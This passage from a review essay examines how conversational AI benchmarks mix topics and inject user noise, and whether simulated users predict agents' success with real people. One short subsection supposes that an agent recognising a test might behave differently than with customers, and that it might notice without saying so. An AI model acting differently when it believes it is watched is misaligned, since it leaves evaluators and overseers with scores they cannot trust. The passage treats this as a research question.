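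The tool task mixes topics. One user asked for Apple's share price and then for the weather in Paris, and the model chose the stock tool for the second request. However, these dialogues contain only the user's messages, so the share price question was still unanswered, and the model may have been dealing with it first. In a live conversation, the agent would normally have answered it already.

Accuracy on this task fell from 98% when the dialogue involved two tools to 64% with five, then rose to 71% with six. The number of turns made little difference. Accuracy was between 74% and 82% at every length except ten turns, where it was 96%. Adding topics therefore seems to have hurt accuracy more than adding turns, at least for the open models, since the commercial ones made few errors.

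Myung also concludes that conversation length matters little for following the rule, citing a peak of 96% at ten turns, but that figure appears only in the results for choosing a tool. Accuracy on the rule was 40% at five turns and 25% at eleven, and it fluctuated in between.

On bookings, models got all three details right in 85% of the dialogues where the user changed their mind, 86% of those with small talk and 91% of those that mentioned other bookings. They made the most mistakes with dates. Some of the errors may be in the answer key. In one published example, the user books a table for 7 pm, mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, and then increases the number of people. The table of results lists 6 pm as the correct time and 7 pm as the model's wrong answer. The two columns may have been swapped in the published table, but people checked only a sample of the keys, so an error in the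 key could also have gone unnoticed.

### Match reports and maths problems

*MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests longer conversations, averaging 33 turns. The model plays a friend who is following a basketball or ice hockey match through text updates. It gives the score after each update and also answers other questions. There are 120 matches, 30 for each of four tasks. In the task-switching matches, each period includes three questions about the match and three unrelated maths problems. A language model marks the answers against a checklist.

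Yang and colleagues conclude that task switching is a significant challenge for models, but they didn't ask the same match questions without the maths. The nearest comparison is with another of the four tasks, which asks for reasoning about different matches and includes no maths. These are scores out of 100:

| Model | Match questions, with maths interleaved | Maths problems | Match reasoning, no maths |
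|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 67.4 | 87.0 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| o1 | 58.3 | 87.6 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 40.7 | 65.8 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4 | 85.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.1 | 39.7 | 36.7 |
| Average of 23 models | 38.0 | 78.5 | 38.8 |

The averages with and without maths differ by less than a point. Interleaving could still have done some harm, since the two sets of questions aren't equally hard. But the low scores on match questions aren't evidence of that, because following a match through dozens of updates was hard for these models anyway.

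Models' scores can fall even when the topic stays the same. In another experiment, the team asked models about the first quarter of a basketball match immediately after that quarter ended, and again after each later quarter. The average score across 19 models fell from 69 after the first quarter to 50 after the fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped only from 91 to 88, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 dropped from 62 to 33. The later quarters contain many similar events that a model could confuse with those of the first.

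The number of turns had a smaller effect. Splitting the same match text into 20 turns, instead of presenting it as one long message, lowered the average score from 56.6 to 53.2. The effect varied a lot by model, with o1 losing 18 points and six of the 19 models improving slightly.

### Unrelated sessions in memory tests

Memory tests mix topics across many separate conversations, or sessions. In LongMemEval (Wu et al., 2024), the model answers questions about a user's past chats. According to *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026), the builders placed the sessions that contain the answer among other sessions in a dated history. Some of the 500 questions require facts from several sessions, and others concern a fact that has since changed. According to *Back to Basics* (2026), the smaller version has about 48 sessions and 104,000 tokens per question, and the larger has about 500 sessions and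 a million tokens.

A model can fail such a test because it didn't find the evidence or because it found the evidence and used it badly. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) isolated the second problem in a newer benchmark. One experiment gave the model all the evidence, surrounded by other sessions. Some were look-alikes, which shared keywords with the evidence but had a different purpose. Others were unrelated, such as fitness chats added to a question about finance.

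Two language-model judges compared each answer with the one that the same model had written from the evidence alone, which counted as 100.

| Model | 10 unrelated sessions | 10 look-alikes | 40 look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66.8 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 | 59.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 71.3 | 63.1 | 57.2 |

Ten unrelated sessions lowered scores less than ten look-alike sessions did, so models seem to ignore a change of subject more easily than irrelevant material on a similar subject. With 40 unrelated sessions, however, all three models scored between about 57 and 60. For the two larger models, that is almost as low as with 40 look-alikes, although Qing and colleagues say the gap remained large throughout. Some of the drop from 100 may also reflect answers that differed from the reference but were no worse.

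Complete memory systems, which had to find the evidence themselves, did no better. Those that searched the original chats scored about 59. Mem0, which stores short extracted facts instead, scored 17.

### More topics or just more text?

A conversation with extra topics usually has more words and turns too, so a lower score may be due to the added length rather than the change of topic. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that length alone can lower scores. When they inserted 30,000 blank tokens between the facts of a problem and the question, GPT-4o's score on school maths fell by 7 points from 87.8%, though a Gemini model's rose by 6. When they used essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy fell by 24%.

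These are very long insertions. A remark about the weather adds perhaps ten words to a shop chat, so the added length is unlikely to explain much of the harm from an aside. Length could explain a good deal of the harm in a memory test with 100,000 tokens.

Accuracy can also fall sharply when a conversation stays on one topic. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) ran 100-turn dialogues in which the model had to keep track of something such as a budget or a warehouse's stock. The questions stayed at the same difficulty, but accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. When a program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The three models were old (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B), and nearly every turn could change the figures they had to track, whereas small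 talk doesn't change them.

To separate the effects of topic and length, a tester needs three versions of the same task: a short conversation, a longer one that stays on topic, and one of the same length that includes other topics. The costs would then be:

cost of length = short score − long on-topic score

cost of mixing topics = long on-topic score − long mixed score

For the lamp cancellation, the mixed version might include six turns about Lisbon, while the on-topic version might include six turns of the same length about the lamp's colour and the bulb it takes. The added turns mustn't change the lamp order or supply a missing detail. An agent might do better on the mixed version, because talk about other lamps might confuse it more than talk about Lisbon.

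Neither Myung nor Yang and colleagues include this control. *Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) comes closer for interleaved tasks. It tested models on tasks such as maintaining a shopping list, first separately and then interleaved in one conversation. GPT-4o earned 69% of the points on separate tasks. With interleaving, it earned 59% when the messages for each task were spread over about 2,000 tokens, 51% over 32,000 and 54% over 120,000. Interleaving seems to have hurt it even in a short stretch of conversation, and going from 32,000 to 120,000 tokens did no further harm. But the shortest version left out one of the eleven tasks, and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on that version than on separate tasks (78% against 75%). The study also had no long version that stayed on one task.

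Two studies of task switches include an on-topic comparison with the same number of turns. *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) placed six solved examples before a question, either from the same task or from a different one, and compared both with no history. On abstract algebra, GPT-4's accuracy rose 0.3% in relative terms after algebra examples, but fell 7.6% after news summaries and 9.2% after film reviews. The margins of error were roughly 3 to 5 points. When the final task was judging whether a film review was positive, no switch changed GPT-4's accuracy by more than 1%.

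The condition without history is important because earlier examples of the same task can teach the model how to do it. GPT-3.5 improved by 16% after seeing algebra examples. Without that condition, the loss of this help might look like harm from the switch. GPT-4 got almost no help from the algebra examples, so its losses are better evidence of harm.

Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, compared the effects of same-task and different-task history, using tasks with text and images. GPT-4.1-mini did 35% worse on image tasks after five examples of a text task than after five examples of the image task itself. When image examples came before text tasks, the drop was only 4.5%. Some of the 35% drop may come from losing the help of the image examples, which would have shown the model what style of caption the scoring rewards.

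Both studies match the number of turns but not the number of words. In their study of models' earlier replies, Li and colleagues controlled length more strictly by repeating neutral text until each replacement had as many words as the original. A tester could match on-topic and off-topic turns in the same way, but would still need to choose the content of added turns carefully because its effect can vary between models. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three small models. With one, misleading turns reduced accuracy more and more as conversations grew, while another kind of added turn went from harmful to helpful. With another, accuracy improved with length whatever kind of turn was added.

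## Does injected noise make a test a better guide to real users?

Noise can improve a test by making simulated users act more like real ones (behavioural realism) or by bringing the score closer to the result with real users (predictive validity). Greater realism doesn't guarantee a more predictive score. A simulated customer who types "cancel lamp order" is more realistic than one who writes three polite sentences, but if the agent cancels the right order for both, the score doesn't change.

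### Resembling users and predicting results

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, define separate goals for training and evaluation. A simulator used to train an agent should do what real users would do in the same situation, while one used to evaluate an agent should minimize the gap between its performance with simulated users and with real ones. In their example, two agents score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators rank the agents correctly, but only the second gives a fair idea of how well they perform with real users.

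They then ranked simulated users of varying patience and attitude by how closely they resembled a reference group of users and, separately, by how well they predicted the agent's success. The two rankings were negatively correlated in six of ten comparisons. This is weak evidence, because each ranking included only four simulated users and a formula with hand-picked weights determined which conversations had succeeded.

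The same separation appears with language models. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared several simulators with 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected on airline and shop tasks. The simulators that most resembled people did not always best reproduce the agent's successes and failures with people.

How closely the simulated customer resembled a real one also depended on the measure. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer, adding automatically generated personas raised its writing-style similarity to the matching human from 0.08 to 0.29 but lowered a language-model judge's similarity score from 0.23 to 0.05. Realism can still help with prediction. Kantharuban and Mueller's own simulator, trained on behaviour and style but not on which conversations had succeeded, reproduced human outcomes better than the other persona methods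 did.

Some tests don't need injected noise to rank systems well. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Its judgements of which results were relevant still ranked search systems much as official assessors did, with a correlation of up to 0.91 (1 would be an identical order). The ranking was based on these judgements, so the simulator's wordiness had little chance to affect it. However, making the simulated users more realistic removed a separate bias from the evaluation.

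A fault can also make a simulator look more realistic. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted one by forcing some simulated users to stop before they could inspect the agent's work. The normal simulator sent more messages than real users did, so cutting its conversations short brought their length closer to that of real conversations and raised some of the realism scores.

The same team compared six simulators on 351 recorded sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and games. The simulator that ranked the agents most accurately was not the most lifelike. Accuracy was judged against a ranking based on real users' reactions, but the same language model labelled both the real and the simulated reactions, so its errors could have affected both.

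### Telling a simulator to act like people

The most direct test of whether added messiness helps predict results with real users is a small experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who had already compared real and simulated customers on τ-bench. They rewrote the instructions for GPT-5-mini, which played the customer, to match how the real customers had behaved. The new prompt told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. They ran both the standard and new prompts on the same 50 tasks, half airline and half retail, with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

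| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words used in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns asking for clarification | 0.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
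| Calibration error | | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The first three measures moved towards the human figures, but the next four moved away from them. The simulator expressed too much uncertainty, and it expressed less emotion although the prompt asked for frustration. Calibration error is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. It rose from 18 percentage points to 29, so the messier simulated customers were a worse guide to the agent's results with people.

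Most of the 6.3-point fall in the User-Sim Index comes from one of its six parts, the score for error reactions, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1 and lowered the index by 3.9 points. Calibration accounts for another 1.8 points, and the other four parts together for about half a point. The error-reaction score depends on rare words. If each customer took about eight turns, the 50 conversations would contain about 400 customer turns, and the fall in emotional turns from 1.3% to 0.7% would amount to two or three messages.

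The calibration figures are also imprecise. The 50 tasks are split into five difficulty groups of about ten, and a success rate based on ten conversations can easily be off by 15 points. Gaps in either direction add to calibration error, so chance tends to inflate it. With the standard prompt, GPT-5-mini's error was 0.10 on all 165 tasks and 0.18 on these 50. That difference of 0.08 is not much smaller than the 0.11 that the new prompt added.

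Zhou and colleagues describe the experiment as small, with one prompt, one simulator and one agent, and they don't rule out prompting. It shows that a sensible list of human traits can fail to make a simulator more useful, partly because the strength of each trait is left to the model. Shim and colleagues' simulator gives a program more control over when noise appears, but they had no success rates from real users to compare with the simulator's.

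### Real users in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues tested predictive validity on a larger scale, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent solved them, from never to always, and picked three from each level. Each participant then played the customer in four of these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

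The team recruited about 40 people for most groups. American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age bands. Participants from other countries were all aged 18 to 34. The team left names and personality cues out of the instructions so that participants would write in their own way.

The agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The averages over all tasks were therefore fairly close, but the results at individual difficulty levels differed much more.

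| Group | Calibration error, points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 11.7 | 50.6% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, AAVE | 20.3 | 39.4% |

The 11-point difference in success rate between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the team allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although that age band included only 22 AAVE speakers. The study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between countries were not significant.

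This makes it hard to choose a single amount of noise. The simulated average of 50% was about right for speakers of Standard American English and more than 10 points too high for AAVE speakers. Noise that lowered the score by 10 points would make the average about right for AAVE speakers and too low for the others.

The choice of user simulator can affect scores as much as injected noise does. On all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o's success rate as the agent was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. That gap of nearly nine points is about as large as the drop that user noise caused in GPT-5.2's score in AgentNoiseBench. Some of the gap may be chance, since repeated runs with either simulator varied by more than three points. The tasks may also have been in Sonnet 4.5's training data.

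### Errors that noise can and can't correct

Noise generally lowers an agent's success rate, so it can correct a simulated score only where that score is too high. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated scores were too low at one difficulty level and too high at another. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On some moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39.0% with participants.

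Suppose that a builder adds noise with a relative drop of 35%, exactly enough to correct the moderate tasks:

| Tasks | People | Simulated, clean | Simulated, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 30.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate | 39.0% | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average success | 34.9% | 30% | 19.5% |
| Calibration error, points | | 25.9 | 15.4 |

The noise removes the error on the moderate tasks but not on the hardest tasks, where the success rate is already 0% and can't fall further. Calibration error drops from 25.9 to 15.4 points. However, the average success rate goes from 4.9 points below the human figure to 15.4 points below it, because the two errors had partly cancelled out and the noise corrected only one of them. A builder who reports only the overall success rate would conclude that the noise had made the test worse.

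Part of the 30.8-point gap may come from how the team chose the tasks. A task went into the hardest group because the agent had failed it five times out of five. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time still fails it five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so a few of the 115 tasks were probably in that group through bad luck. Running the simulation again on the chosen tasks would show how much of the gap came from this selection.

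Seshadri and colleagues reran their test with a changed prompt. The simulated customers had used polite words in 39% of their turns, twice the human rate, so the team told them to use them at most once or twice per conversation. The average success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. Calibration error fell by 4 to 6 points for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans, but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 point for Nigerians.

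Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different difficulty level. Seshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, though some tasks would probably have moved with the old prompt too. Regrouping the tasks changes the calibration error by itself, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from reducing politeness.

Other simulators underestimate how often an agent succeeds with real users. Phan and colleagues report that an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users on τ-bench and with 82% to 84% of users simulated by three leading commercial models. When two small Qwen models played the user, the success rate was about 15 points below the human figure. Noise might help with the commercial models, but it would make the Qwen results even less accurate. The size of these gaps is uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues also obtained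 63.6%, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap for the commercial models may reflect a stronger agent.

Conversations with simulated users can fail as often as those with people but for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault in each. The agent alone was responsible for 49% of the failures with simulated users and 24% of those with people. People caused 62% of their failures themselves, for example by misunderstanding something or carrying out only part of the task. Solvable noise keeps the correct outcome reachable, so it can't reproduce a failure in which the user never asks for the right thing. Some of those human failures wouldn't occur in a real shop, though, because customers there have no written instructions to misread.

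### Trying the simulator on a worse agent

A company usually wants to test an agent that no customer has used yet. A simulator that reproduces old conversations well may react wrongly to a new agent. To test for this, Meshi and Goldman built ConvApparel, a collection of clothes-shopping conversations. A helpful agent handled 80% of the tasks, and an agent that misread keywords and dwelt on trivia handled the other 20%. After each task, the 897 shoppers reviewed the conversation and rated how they had felt at each turn. Average frustration was 0.06 with the helpful agent and 0.16 with the unhelpful one.

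The team built three simulators. One had only written instructions, another received three similar human conversations as examples at every turn, and the third was a Gemini model trained further on the human conversations. To measure realism, the team trained another Gemini model, a discriminator, to estimate the probability that a person produced a given conversation. It classified 99% of unseen conversations correctly. A simple program using only words and pairs of words classified 92% correctly, so wording alone was enough to identify most of the simulated conversations.

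The discriminator gave all three simulators an average score of 0.004 out of 1, but its results depend on which simulators it was trained on. A version trained to detect the instruction-only simulator recognised 4% of the further-trained simulator's conversations, while a version trained on the further-trained simulator recognised 96% of the instruction-only one's. A simulator that passes such a test may simply have flaws that the discriminator wasn't trained to detect.

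In the second part of the validation, the two simulators based on human data drew only on conversations with the good agent and were then tested with the bad one. Their simulated users lost patience with it, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. The discriminator could identify all three simulators as artificial almost every time, but these two still responded in the right direction to an agent absent from their data. For a company comparing a new agent with its old one, that response matters more than convincing typing errors.

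The result is limited evidence of predictive validity. A language model rated the simulators' frustration, and its ratings of human conversations correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own reports (0.17). Outside human raters did no better. The closest measure to a task outcome was whether the shopper accepted a recommendation, and the 10.8% fall in acceptance among people was not statistically significant. The study also used only one kind of bad agent. In Google's summary of the work, Meshi and Goldman say that how realistic a simulator must be to train a robust agent is still an open question.

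### Could noise hide the test?

If a program can usually identify a simulated shopper by word choice, the agent may be able to as well. An agent that recognises a test might behave differently than it would with a customer, which would make its score a poorer guide. Messier messages might make recognition less likely, or more likely if the noise is odd, as with the simulator that put a dash in 73% of its turns.

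Researchers can use what a model writes while reasoning to measure whether it recognizes a test. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts tentative remarks such as "this might be a test" as well as confident ones. It counts speculation about the user's motives only if the model connects it to being tested. The idea that noise disguises a test is a guess until researchers apply such a guide to the same tasks with clean and noisy users. A low score could also mean that the model noticed the test but didn't write that down.

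### Scripts by people, recordings and small checks

A benchmark builder can also start with conversations written by people instead of adding noise to artificial ones. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional script writers to create UPHELD, a set of 800 conversations about everyday matters such as cancelling a subscription or fixing a printer. The writers chose the length of each conversation, and the average was about 11 turns. Language models then wrote their own version of each next turn, and five people compared it with the human version for content, style and whether it was a reasonable reply.

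People wrote the conversations, but they aren't a sample of what customers type. Proofreaders checked them for coherence, and the team revised or removed weak ones, which probably removed some of the messiness. In the published examples, even the customer with the broken printer writes in complete, punctuated sentences. The user also can't react to the model's reply, and the test has no booking or order to check at the end. UPHELD is therefore better suited to testing whether a reply fits a conversation than to predicting how often an agent will complete a task. It is also useful for checking automatic judges, since Subasic and colleagues found that single language-model judges agreed poorly with the human ratings. Combining several signals improved the correlation by about 30%.

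Recorded conversations contain natural noise, but they don't contain replies to a new agent's questions. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues therefore give the new agent a real user's opening message and files, then have a simulator continue the conversation using a profile of that user's goal, requirements, manner and reasons for stopping. This preserves the natural noise in the first message, but any later noise has to come from the simulator. Kantharuban and Mueller use a similar method, partly so that a costly set of human conversations can be reused with later agents. In voice tests, recordings can be used unchanged, and replacing synthetic speech with real speech mostly changed scores by only a point or two.

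The remaining option is to check simulated results against results from a small number of people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The builder should report whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions stay the same.

A small check against human conversations can catch large errors in a simulator's results. With 100 human conversations and a success rate of about 64%, the margin of error is roughly 9 points either way, which is small enough to show that a simulated rate of 78% is too high. A check of this size is less useful for ranking similar agents, because with 100 conversations each, the margin on the difference between two agents is about 13 points.

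The result also depends on which outcome the builder checks. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people do two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and then had a simulated twin of each person repeat them. The twins matched the people well on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9, but chose the same product only about 2% of the time. The F1 score may overstate the match, because twins that always bought something would also score 0.9 if 82% of the people did. A shop interested in the number of sales would draw the opposite conclusion from one interested in which products sell.

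### The case for stress tests

A stress test can be worthwhile even if it predicts nothing about the average user, just as engineers can learn where a bridge gives way by loading it far beyond its normal traffic. To show that an agent has a fault, a test needs only a message that a real customer could plausibly write and that a competent agent could get right. The simulated customer doesn't have to be polite as often as real customers are, or pass a discriminator.

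This defence supports the claim that an agent can fail in a certain way, but not claims about how often it will fail in use or which of two agents will serve customers better. A developer can make the first claim from a single well-checked conversation, such as the one in which an agent moved a confirmed restaurant booking during one of StressSim's worst-case searches. For the other two, the developer needs results from real users, because an agent that copes better with rare contradictions may still do worse on the ordinary requests that a shop mostly receives.
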